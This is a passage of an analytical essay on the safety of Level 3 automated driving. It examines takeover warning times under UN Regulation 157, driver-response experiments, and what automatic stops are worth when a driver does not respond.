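Volvo's Trent Victor, who with Bobbie Seppelt had advised the industry that it could drop Level 3, told The Verge in April 2016 that Volvo considered Level 3 unsafe. He argued that a driver who is free to write emails or watch a video cannot realistically be ready to take over at a moment's notice. He also wanted supervised and unsupervised driving to feel quite different, so that people would always know which one they were in. A longer takeover warning would not resolve this second concern, which is about confusion between modes.

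Volvo's head of research and development, Mertens, also wanted to skip Level 3. In The Drive's *Volvo R&D Chief on Tesla's Autopilot*, he imagines a car that suddenly cannot manage a tight corner and needs help from a driver who is not ready. He thought people might need 10 to 35 seconds to engage fully with driving again. UN Regulation 157 ordinarily allows drivers ten seconds to take over, which is the bottom of his range. But the driver in his example gets almost no warning, and a Level 3 system should avoid that situation by handing over earlier or by staying off such roads.

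Volvo preferred Level 4, which makes the car more expensive to build. According to an explanation of Volvo's position in Robotics Law Journal (2017), a Level 4 car needs parallel systems in case one fails, because nobody in the car has to act as the fallback. Volvo had planned to lend 100 autonomous SUVs to families in a trial called Drive Me, but by December 2017 it was scaling the trial back, as Hawkins (2017) reported in *Volvo is reportedly scaling back its ambitious self-driving car experiment*.

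Volvo's goal still differed from Waymo's. Its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said in 2016 that the company had no ambition to build a car that drives itself around cities. In Autocar Professional's *Volvo opts against fully autonomous cars in urban areas*, he describes an autopilot for dull stretches that lets the driver sit back and do something else. Autocar's *Why Volvo is redefining autonomous driving* adds that he thought the driver of an automated Volvo would be expected to take control when the system determines that automated driving is no longer safe.

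A driver would find that very hard to tell apart from Level 3. The difference is what the car does when the driver ignores the request. UN Regulation 157 requires an automatic stop at Level 3 too, so Volvo's position is closer to the defence of Level 3 than the word "skip" suggests. The two differ mainly in how reliable that stop must be and whether the driver is still needed to handle some failures.

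Volvo later stopped using SAE International's scale. In January 2022 it announced Ride Pilot, a feature for certain highways that would not require hands on the wheel or eyes on the road (Hawkins, *Volvo confident it can get its ‘unsupervised’ highway driving mode approved*). When it unveiled the electric EX90, Volvo said that driving would be either supervised or unsupervised, and it saw no need for hands-free Level 2 systems either (Ulrich, *Volvo's New Sensor Sweet*). CarExpert reported that Jim Rowan, Samuelsson's successor, called the scale "nonsense" and recognised only two levels, hands on the wheel and hands off it.

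Volvo did not reverse its position as Ford did, but it became more cautious about when unsupervised driving would arrive. Auto Express' *Volvo won't implement full self-driving technology until it's "100 per cent safe"* reports that in 2024 one of the company's safety managers, Claudia Zarre, said, without giving a launch date, that full self-driving needed "a perfect environment" to meet Volvo's standards, including good road markings and signs.

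### Waymo's driverless record

Of the three, Google's decision has worked out best. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This shows that a company can skip Level 3 and still build a very safe service. It isn't evidence that Level 3 is dangerous, because the comparison includes no Level 3 cars and its human benchmark leaves out freeways, the roads carmakers design Level 3 for.

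Freeways are still difficult for cars without a driver. In June 2026 Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways because they had entered construction zones, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. By August Waymo was preparing to test driverless cars on freeways in Dallas. A Level 3 car can prompt its user to take over at a construction zone, but a robotaxi has no user to do so, so Waymo has to develop cars that can handle these zones or keep them off the freeway.

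## Does a longer warning make the handover safe?

Defenders of Level 3 accept much of what worried Google and Volvo, but reply that the car can give its driver more notice. They mainly argue that the risk of a handover depends on the time budget, the time between the takeover request and when the driver must be in control. If they are right, engineers can solve the critics' central problem, because they can choose how early a car warns its driver, even though they can do little about human attention.

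An experiment on a test track near Gothenburg supported the claim. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) had 48 Volvo employees follow another car for half an hour, until it swerved aside to reveal a stationary dummy car three seconds ahead. For 33 of them, the test car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was steering it with concealed controls (a "Wizard of Oz" experiment). These participants could read or use a phone, and they received a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before they would have reached the dummy. The other 15 drove with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver.

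None of the participants hit the dummy, and those with 18 seconds' warning braked earliest, before the car in front had moved aside. Those with 9 seconds' warning reacted slightly later than the cruise-control group. In an earlier experiment with the same obstacle, about a third of drivers crashed after supervising a nearly perfect Level 2 system that gave no warning, and those who crashed had expected the car to act. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because the Level 2 drivers also had a different task. But it is consistent with Pipkorn and colleagues' view that a takeover request makes it clear to people who is driving.

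Thirty-three people are too few to rule out rare failures. If one driver in twenty could not manage this handover, a group of 33 would include no such driver 18% of the time. The experimenters also knew where the dummy was, so they could always give the warning on time, whereas a production car has to detect the problem itself.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record. It sets the time budget indirectly, by forbidding the car to begin its automatic stop until ten seconds after the takeover request starts. Until then the system must keep driving. It may slow the car but not stop it, unless something such as an obstacle requires it. Within four seconds the warning must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration.

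The regulation makes an exception for severe faults, such as a loss of power or a brake failure, and lets the car begin its automatic stop immediately. A single failed sensor does not normally count as severe, so the driver still gets ten seconds. During an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a crash, the car may also prevent the driver from taking control until the danger has passed.

Drivers get a longer warning before planned events. The United Nations requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if nobody responds. During an automatic stop, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes nine seconds and 163 metres. A car that holds its speed for the first ten seconds after the request must therefore warn its driver at least 19 seconds, or 524 metres, before a motorway exit.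 At 60 km/h, the warning must come at least 14 seconds, or 201 metres, before the exit.

For unplanned events, the car only has to request a handover once it detects them, which may be much too late to give the driver ten seconds' notice. In ten seconds a car travels about 2.8 metres for every km/h of its speed. The minimum distance at which the regulation requires sensors to reliably recognise what is ahead is far shorter than that.

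| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Minimum forward detection range | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 83 m | 3.1 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

A car that only just meets the standard might first recognise a broken-down lorry four seconds before reaching it at 130 km/h. Under the regulation, the car must respond in those four seconds without the driver's help, and the detection ranges are based on it braking at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres for the system to react. The ten-second warning is for situations in which the car can safely keep driving for a while, or can stop by itself if necessary.

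The UN's vehicle standards forum raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). To exceed 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lanes during its automatic stop and must have a longer detection range. The ten-second warning did not change. A person needs no more time to put down a phone at 130 km/h than at 60, but the car travels more than twice as far in that time, and a crash at that speed involves 4.7 times the energy.

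### Checking that the driver is available

A longer warning doesn't help a driver who is asleep, so the regulation also requires driver monitoring. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs in the past 30 seconds have indicated that the driver is available. Signs may include blinking, whether the eyes are closed, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver operates.

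When those signs stop, the car must warn the driver at once, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. In the slowest case the rules allow, a person who dozes off just after the last check could sleep for 55 seconds before the automatic stop begins: 30 seconds until the system notices, 15 of warning and 10 of takeover request. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres in that time. The system is still driving throughout, so the delay matters mainly if a problem arises that the system can't handle during those 55 seconds. Manufacturers can make their systems react sooner.

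The regulation has a separate test for attentiveness at the handover. If the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that they are attentive, but this test does not apply when the driver uses the off switch. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task.

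These checks are useful, but none of them measures whether the driver understands the traffic. A driver absorbed in a novel still blinks and shifts in the seat, and one who looked up half a second ago is facing the road. Regulators are still debating what the fallback-ready user must be able to do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the same UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, asks regulators to define the role of the "fallback user" clearly and in the same way everywhere.

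### The average driver and the slowest few

Most drivers react in much less than ten seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 520 cases from earlier experiments, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because experimenters gave people different tasks, made the situation more or less urgent and defined a takeover differently. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of its travel.

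Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because the times are skewed, with some people taking far longer than the rest. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, 5% of such drivers would need more than 7.8 seconds, and about 1 in 80 would need more than ten. The true share of very slow responses could be higher or lower, but if the lognormal is roughly right, a million handovers of this kind would produce about 12,000 in which the driver had done nothing when the ten seconds ran out.

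Some people do not respond to a takeover request at all. The testing company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden ran a track experiment with 49 people, aged 18 to 56, in a car that seemed to drive itself. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports that people took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel after a clear request. That is nearly twice the pooled average for a first steering or braking action, even though putting hands on the wheel should come earlier. Four people never tried to take over. A longer warning might have prompted some of them to act, but a car's design cannot depend on that.

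Extra warning time helps drivers who respond. In a review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, each additional second of warning lengthened takeover times by only 0.27 seconds, leaving drivers most of that second to look around and decide what to do. That estimate comes mostly from simulator studies with short warnings. On the test track, people took about as long to look up, put the phone away and grasp the wheel with 18 seconds' warning as with 9, so they had nearly all of the extra 9 seconds left.

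Beyond some point, more warning probably stops helping. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes much too long. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. One experiment in their review tested warnings of 3 to 60 seconds and found ten acceptable, while in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Researchers they cite have recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds.

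The researchers propose replacing the fixed warning time with one that adapts to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver will take, based on the traffic and on what the cameras show the driver doing, and add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budgets added six seconds to that. By that standard, a ten-second warning is about right for an average driver but too short for one who needs eight seconds to take over. An adaptive budget would serve slow drivers better, but only if the car detects the need for a handover early enough to choose when to alert the driver.

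The road scene matters as well as the driver. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) varied both the hazard and the distraction in a driving simulator, and the type of hazard had the larger effect on how people drove. A moving pedestrian led to longer and more erratic manoeuvres than a crash scene blocking the road, while conversation or holding information in memory made less difference. Neither task takes the driver's eyes off the road, however, so the result provides little evidence about a commuter reading a book.

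### Hands on the wheel before eyes on the road

A person can take control of a car without knowing what is around it. The clearest evidence comes from *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022), a study on a public road in Gothenburg. It recorded where 30 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, looked before and after four takeover requests each. They again sat in a Wizard of Oz car, this time in ordinary traffic with a speed limit of 70 or 80 km/h. The car drove for four to six minutes at a time, and they could bring a magazine or phone to use while it did.

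When driving manually, drivers looked at the road ahead about 75% of the time. With the automation on, the median fell to 41%, and one person looked away for about five minutes. The share of gazes on the road was 37% at the moment of the request to take over, but only 8% one second later, because drivers looked down at the instrument display to find out what the request meant. They glanced back at the display repeatedly over the next few seconds. Their attention to the road returned to the level of manual driving about 15 seconds after the request.

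The six-second countdown on that display had ended well before then. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), a companion study with the same set-up, found that all 30 drivers switched the automation off within ten seconds. That is a good result for Level 3, and better than the critics might have expected. But it also means that people could be driving for five seconds or more before watching the road as drivers normally do. If they took over at exactly ten seconds, they would cover 83 metres in those five seconds at 60 km/h and 181 metres at 130 km/h.

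The 15 seconds is a rough figure. The researchers counted only the road ahead, so they scored a driver who sensibly checked the mirrors as looking away. The display also drew drivers' eyes down. Projecting the message onto the windscreen might shorten the delay, though drivers could still stare at the message instead of the traffic. Drivers got no faster over four requests in an hour, but they might after months of owning the car. The figure may also be too low, because a driver who is watching the road ahead could still miss a motorcycle in the blind spot.

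These experiments were part of L3Pilot, a European project that Volkswagen led from 2017 to 2021. Its 70 vehicles covered more than 400,000 kilometres of motorway, with the automation driving for half of that distance, according to Chalmers, the Gothenburg university where Pipkorn worked. Pipkorn concluded that people can take over in real traffic but need up to ten seconds to complete the whole sequence of actions. UN Regulation 157 guarantees only ten seconds, which leaves the slowest drivers no margin. She also recommended that the automation remain responsible for safe driving until it switches off, and preferably for some time afterwards.

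The regulation provides for some help after the handover. The car may keep correcting the steering for a short while, gradually reducing the help, and emergency braking must stay on. The car may not switch straight into another mode that continuously steers or controls speed, because the driver might not realise that they need to supervise it. The permitted help could stop the car from wobbling out of its lane or hitting the car in front, but the system is no longer driving.

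Some people may never disengage as far as Level 3 allows. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional Dutch driving assessors into real traffic jams in late 2024 and asked them to think aloud. The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the view ahead, while a professional drove from the front seat. They were allowed to take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road, but they mostly kept watching the traffic and sometimes took over unprompted to keep up with the flow. When asked to take over, they wanted to check their surroundings immediately and to know the reason for the request.

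People who behave like this will need less of the ten seconds. But the assessors train driving examiners, knew that researchers were listening and used the system only briefly, so they are probably close to the best case. The dummy wheel also did not control the car, so the study could not measure how well they would have driven afterwards. Their behaviour does suggest what good use of Level 3 might look like. Bazilinskyy and colleagues think such use blurs the line between Level 3 and Level 2, and a buyer who wanted to read might reasonably question paying extra for Level 3.

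### A warning the car never gives

A longer warning depends on the car detecting the problem. UN Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand over, but no rule can guarantee that it will. Critics can therefore accept everything the defenders claim about a ten-second warning and still object that the driver gets one only when the system is working well enough to give it.

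The Dresden researchers also tested takeovers without a warning, and the results show that the person in a Level 3 car is almost no protection against an error the system has missed. In the DEKRA experiment, the car drifted slowly towards the oncoming lane while people read or answered emails. Nobody took over in time and safely. Six people reacted late but just kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. An earlier experiment with 36 people, described in TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), used three unannounced errors: crossing a stop line, drifting out of the lane and swerving around an obstacle that wasn't there. Depending on the error, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed among people doing a task on a tablet, and 24% to 61% failed among people whose only job was to watch. The researchers staged every error, so neither experiment shows how often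 a production car makes such errors. Cars approved under UN Regulation 157 also stay off roads with stop signs or unseparated oncoming traffic, though they could drift into the next lane on a motorway.

Late detection is a milder form of the same problem. To give 18 seconds' warning at 130 km/h, as in the successful track experiment, a car would need information about the road 650 metres ahead, more than four times the detection range the regulation requires. A digital map can supply that information for an exit or a tunnel, and live traffic data might supply it for roadworks, but neither will show a mattress that fell off a van a minute ago. Slowing down helps more. A car covers 150 metres in 4.2 seconds at 130 km/h and in nine seconds at 60 km/h, which is one reason the original 60 km/h limit made Level 3 so much easier to defend.

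### Which handovers ten seconds covers

A ten-second warning is enough when the car can keep driving competently until the handover, the driver is awake, and the road is easy to drive in the first moments afterwards. The end of the commuter's jam meets these conditions. So does a motorway exit, where the driver gets more than ten seconds. A failed sensor on a quiet, straight stretch probably does too, as long as the car can still drive competently with its remaining sensors.

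It is less clear that ten seconds is enough for a handover at high speed into complicated traffic. At the start of roadworks, a driver might have to merge within a few seconds of taking the wheel, which requires knowing what is behind and alongside as well as ahead. The Gothenburg results suggest that many people would still be working that out. The Gothenburg drivers were travelling at 70 or 80 km/h and the Dutch assessors at 60 or less, so neither study tests the 130 km/h that the regulation now permits. A cautious manufacturer could slow the car well before the handover, or avoid handovers in such places.

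Extending the warning to 15 or 20 seconds would make these fast handovers safer when the car can predict them early enough. It would not help with a sudden obstacle, which the car has to avoid by itself, or with a hazard the car never detects. It also would not reliably help a driver who has fallen asleep or frozen, because that person may not respond however long the car waits.

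## What happens if the driver does not take over?

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, a car can either switch off its automation anyway or keep driving itself until it has stopped. SAE International's definition of Level 3 allows both designs, but UN Regulation 157 allows only the second. Defenders of Level 3 rely heavily on that difference.

### Where the definition puts the automatic stop

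The first edition of SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems* (2014), classified a car that could stop by itself when the driver did not take over as high automation, now called Level 4, rather than conditional automation, or Level 3. In the description quoted by Inagaki and Sheridan, a high automation system would warn the driver several seconds before they were needed, but could reach a minimal risk condition by itself if they did not respond.

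The next edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), now required Level 4 systems to work without any expectation that a person would respond. Level 3 still left the fallback to the user, which Inagaki and Sheridan took to mean that the system switches off some seconds after its request, whether or not anybody has taken over. A car that asked for help and then stopped by itself no longer fitted either level well, because it did more than Level 3 required but was still designed for a driver who would respond.

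In June 2018 SAE International added a note saying that a Level 3 system may, in some circumstances, automatically bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop. The note also says that doing this in only some cases does not make a system Level 4. This allowed manufacturers to build the capability into Level 3 cars but did not require it.

The 2021 edition kept this arrangement. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chief change was new language meant to clarify the difference between Levels 3 and 4. The edition also uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for what a vehicle does when its driving system has failed and no one has taken over. The usual example is stopping in the current lane. Because the definition assigns this response to the vehicle rather than the driving system, a car can have such a strategy and remain Level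 3.

In September 2026, SAE International replaced the 2021 edition and rewrote the one-line descriptions of the levels. Level 3 now has "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", while at Level 4 human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". SAE International warns that these lines are not the definitions, but the new wording puts the boundary between the levels in a sensible place. Cars at both levels may ask a person to drive, but only a Level 3 car depends on that person to mitigate the risk.

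### The stop that UN Regulation 157 requires

If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The United Nations tells manufacturers to aim for the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances. Its examples are an emergency lane or hard shoulder, the slowest lane of traffic and, last, the car's current lane. The car must change lanes if it can and if a safer stopping place requires it; a car that can't change lanes stops in its current one. Only cars approved for more than 60 km/h need to be able to change lanes, so a system built for traffic jams can meet the rule by stopping in its lane on the motorway.

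The rules for getting to the shoulder are meant to make the car predictable. It normally waits three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes, and it swaps its hazard lights for an indicator while it crosses. It may make a driver behind brake at up to 3.7 metres per second squared, compared with 3 in an ordinary lane change. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop partly over the line.

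During the manoeuvre, the car also makes a last attempt to rouse the driver. It must keep up a visual signal along with a sound or vibration, and it may also brake briefly. A driver who responds before the manoeuvre ends can still take the wheel or press the off switch.

Once the car has stopped, the system shuts down. The hazard lights stay on, the car must not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until they restart the engine. The restart requirement discourages people from treating the stop as a convenience. It also means that the person who failed to respond has to drive away manually.

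The guarantee is weaker after a severe failure because, according to the regulation, the car may no longer be able to meet all the requirements.

### What keeping control is worth

Inagaki and Sheridan tried to make the case for the automatic stop mathematically. They compared designs by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the driver responds, *a* the benefit of a successful takeover, *b* the benefit of the car's own fallback, and *c* the harm from a moving car that nobody is driving.

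Suppose the driver responds to the warning with probability *p*. A car that switches off when the warning ends provides benefit *a* if the driver responds and causes harm *c* if they don't, so its expected value is *ap* − *c*(1−*p*). A car that keeps control until the driver acts provides benefit *b* instead of causing harm *c* when the driver doesn't respond, so its expected value is *ap* + *b*(1−*p*). Keeping control therefore adds (*b*+*c*)(1−*p*).

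The paper gives no values for these quantities, so I use invented ones to illustrate the formula. Suppose drivers respond 95% of the time, a successful takeover is worth 1, an automatic stop is worth 0.6 because it leaves the car stranded, and an uncontrolled car is worth −20. The car that switches off then scores 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05, and the car that keeps control scores 0.95 + 0.03 = 0.98. With these numbers, switching off is worse than not having offered the handover, even though drivers respond 95% of the time.

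In an intermediate design, the driver can veto the request and have the car bring itself to a stop. An awake driver may look up, see a confusing scene and not feel able to take over. Without a veto, the driver has no way to tell the car this, and the automation switches off regardless. Even in the veto design, it still switches off if the driver neither takes over nor vetoes. If *v* is the chance of a veto, the veto adds (*b*+*c*)*v* to the value of the simplest design. Inagaki and Sheridan call this amount the value of veto power.

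| What the car does after its request | Expected value | With the invented numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off when the warning ends | *ap* − *c*(1−*p*) | −0.05 |
| Stops if the driver vetoes, otherwise switches off | *ap* + *bv* − *c*(1−*p*−*v*) | 0.57, if *v* is 0.03 |
| Keeps control until the driver acts | *ap* + *b*(1−*p*) | 0.98 |

The veto helps drivers who know they are in trouble, but not those who are asleep. A car that keeps control helps both, since a hesitant driver can simply do nothing. A veto might still be useful in such a car, because it could let the driver start the stop sooner. UN Regulation 157 does not provide for this, so a driver who decides after two seconds that they cannot handle the situation has to wait out the rest of the ten-second warning, unless the car has a severe fault.

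Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the best design fit none of the levels on the scale. It was not Level 3 as the 2016 edition described it, because the car performed the fallback when the driver didn't, and it was not Level 4, because the driver still had a duty to respond. They proposed that SAE International either fill the gap between them with the 2014 category of high automation or rewrite Level 3 so that the car carries on when the driver doesn't respond. Without one of these changes, they argued, Level 3 was not a sound target for engineers. The note that SAE International added four months after their paper only partly makes the second change, since it allows the automatic stop without requiring it.

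Their proof is correct but shows only that having a backup is better than having none, provided the backup is better than an uncontrolled car, which few people would dispute. The formula is more useful for showing how much each design depends on the driver. Each extra percentage point of drivers who respond adds 0.21 to the car's value if it switches off, but only 0.004 if it keeps control. The critics' evidence about inattentive people is therefore a strong objection to a car with no automatic stop, but a much weaker one to a car with a good stop.

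### When the assumptions fail

The calculation uses the same value of *p* for every design because the driver gets the same information and the same time in each. But owners will learn what their car does, and a person who knows that ignoring the chime leads to a gentle stop has less reason to put the film away than one who knows it leads to a crash. Such an effect would fit with the experiment in which people braked later after the automation had always worked without their help.

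With the invented numbers, this objection is weak by itself. Even if nobody ever responded, the car that keeps control would score 0.6, well above the simpler car's −0.05. For the objection to succeed, the threat of switching off would have to make drivers almost perfectly reliable. If it got 999 in 1,000 to respond, the simpler car would score 0.979, and the car with the stop would score lower than that only if its drivers' response rate dropped below about 95%. Drivers don't seem to be nearly that reliable. In DEKRA's track experiment, 4 of 49 never tried to take over.

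Inagaki and Sheridan also treat *b* as a benefit, but a car stopped in a fast lane may be a serious hazard. Suppose the stop is harmful on average, with *b* at −5. At a 95% response rate, the score is then 0.70. It is still better for the system to keep control than to switch off, as it is whenever the stop is less bad than a car with nobody driving.

The two objections are much stronger together. If *b* is −5 and reliance on the stop lowers the response rate in the car that keeps control below 82.5%, that car does worse than the one that switches off. Complacency therefore matters more for a manufacturer whose cars stop in fast traffic than for one whose cars reliably reach the shoulder. Because drivers may come to rely on the automatic stop, a response rate measured in drivers who did not know about it may be higher than the rate among owners who do.

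The value of *b* also depends on whether the car can still stop itself, because the fault that triggers the takeover request will sometimes damage the fallback too. If one automatic stop in ten failed, and each failure were as bad as leaving the car uncontrolled, the average value of *b* would drop from 0.6 to −1.46. Spare brakes, steering and power supplies reduce this risk, but the formula leaves out their cost.

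Finally, a driver who responds does not always drive well. Inagaki and Sheridan considered a car that slows down as it issues the request, which gives the driver more time and may make them less likely to panic. They found that this always helps if the car would otherwise switch off, but if the car keeps control, it helps only when the driver is more dependable than the automation in that emergency. When the driver is less dependable, encouraging them to take over makes the outcome worse, and the safest response to the request could be not to take over. Some drivers in Gothenburg switched the automation off before they were properly watching the road, which suggests that a driver could be less dependable in practice.

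### Koopman's dilemma

In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that a car that meets only J3016's requirements for Level 3 would be acceptably safe. He is particularly worried about failures the car gives no warning of because the driver is expected to notice them. Many people already drive with a flat tyre or a smoking engine without noticing, and someone absorbed in a video game is unlikely to do better. If a wheel comes off in fast rush-hour traffic, the car will probably hit a neighbouring car before even an alert person understands what is happening.

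Koopman considers several solutions. A manufacturer could monitor drivers well enough to keep them ready to act, but this is harder than at Level 2 because the driver has even less to do. It could also build a car that reaches a minimal risk condition whatever goes wrong, so that a driver takeover is preferable but not necessary. Koopman points out that such a car is by definition capable of Level 4.

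Defenders of Level 3 face a dilemma. A car that always reaches a safe state without the driver's help is safe because it is effectively Level 4, while the safety of any other Level 3 car sometimes depends on a driver who has been reading.

Koopman also describes a route between the two. The manufacturer limits the car to conditions in which stopping in lane is safe enough, as long as it doesn't happen too often. The car pulls over to the roadside when it can and otherwise stops in lane. It must also detect every vehicle failure that matters for driving, even with the driver asleep, because an undetected failure wouldn't trigger the fallback. He thought that UN Regulation 157, which then applied only up to 60 km/h, was moving roughly toward this approach. He took its implicit reasoning to be that other vehicles in a traffic jam are moving slowly.

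The same reasoning suggests the best reply to the dilemma, which is that a car can stop safely in most cases but not all, and a driver who usually responds covers some of the rest. Suppose the car fails to reach an acceptable stop in 2% of the cases in which it needs to, and the driver fails to respond properly in 5%. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 1 of every 1,000 handovers, compared with 20 failures for the car alone and 50 for the driver alone. Such a car is not Level 4, because it can't be trusted by itself, but with the driver it has a twentieth as many failures.

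Much depends on whether the failures are independent, because conditions such as heavy rain can cause the cameras and the driver to fail together. If the driver failed every time the car did, there would be 20 failures in 1,000, and the driver would have prevented none of them. The true figure lies between that and the figure for independent failures, and a manufacturer who wants to use this argument has to show where. Measuring how often people respond to takeover requests on a clear day, in situations the car could have handled itself, isn't enough.

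Part of the dilemma is how to define a minimal risk condition. In a 2022 essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that the definition can erase the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4. If the term means whatever state a given system can reach in the circumstances, then a car that can only stop in its lane reaches its minimal risk condition every time. It would count as Level 4, and there would be no Level 3. Yet a car that stops when its driver doesn't respond, but doesn't consistently reach the shoulder, has long been the standard example of Level 3.

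Walker Smith proposed replacing the single term with two. The attainable condition is the best state the particular system can reach. The expected condition is the state a fully working system should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road, and is normally a stop outside the lanes of traffic. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but it falls short of the expectation because a system with better backup would have reached the shoulder.

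Under this scheme, a developer who calls a feature Level 4 promises that it will reliably reach the expected condition. A Level 3 developer makes no such promise, which is why the car needs a person. Walker Smith admits that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw (it isn't obvious which side a brake actuator falls on). Still, his distinction explains why a car with an automatic stop need not be Level 4. It does not resolve the worry about safety, and he doesn't claim that it does. A Level 3 car may stop in a live lane, as its level allows, and be hit by a lorry.

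Koopman later came close to dropping the question of labels. In *What Happens After The Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?* (2022), he wrote that the car has to do something reasonable if the driver takes a long time to respond, and that an in-lane stop may be good enough in some cases but not in others. He thought this arguably pushes the system in practice towards being "a very low-end Level 4". A defender of Level 3 can accept that description, but it means that much of these cars' safety comes from the automatic stop rather than the handover.

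A car classified as Level 4 is also not necessarily safe. In a 2021 post, Koopman imagines a car that pulls over every kilometre and waits for its driver to get it moving again. He writes that this car could legitimately be called Level 4, but that a breakdown lane is not an especially safe place to wait for a sleeping driver to wake up.

### In lane or on the shoulder

The danger of an in-lane stop depends mostly on how fast other traffic is moving. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 42 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 136 metres from 130 km/h. Drivers immediately behind the car will see it slow down with its hazard lights on, but those who arrive later may be following a van that swerves out of the lane at the last moment and reveals the stationary car, much as the leading car did in the Gothenburg experiment.

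Limiting the system to low speeds does not fully solve this. The commuter's car asks for a takeover because the jam is clearing. If the commuter has fallen asleep, the car will stop just as the traffic around it speeds up, and within a minute vehicles may be approaching at 100 km/h or more. The argument that stopping in a jam is safe holds for a sensor fault in the middle of the jam, but it is much weaker when the jam is clearing, which is the most predictable reason for a handover, unless the system can continue slowly or move to the edge of the road.

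Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what happens after the car has stopped, which they say most earlier work ignores. They write about private cars that need no driver and can call on a remote operator. A Level 3 car instead has someone in the driver's seat, but that person has just failed to answer a takeover request.

A minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available, and may still be unacceptable. People do not usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe, so there is a strong reason to get the car moving again or at least onto the shoulder. But moving it has risks too. A car with a failed component might swerve into a faster lane and stop there, which would be worse. Drivers who are used to steering around the stationary car may be confused when it sets off. In town or on a country road, traffic is slower and people are more used to finding a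 stopped vehicle in the way.

The hard shoulder of a motorway is usually the least risky place to stop, but it may not remain so as traffic changes. It can also be difficult to leave. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to drive normally once the rain has passed, but it still has to pull out from a standstill into fast traffic. Kröger and Brettin think an operator might reasonably decide to leave it where it is. If the shoulder has also become a bad place to stay, the operator may have no acceptable option.

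The reason for the stop also matters, because a rain shower passes without help but a car with a dead power supply has to be towed. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons, including flash ice, software errors, failed power supplies and passengers who interfere with the controls. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, they worked through five of them as branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. In most of the sequences the car could start its manoeuvre and reach a stop, but in some it would have kept driving in conditions that broke traffic rules or lay outside its design. These are the judgements of a small group, not test results, and the paper says its comparison of risks is only illustrative. They still give reason not to assume that the automatic stop always begins when it should.

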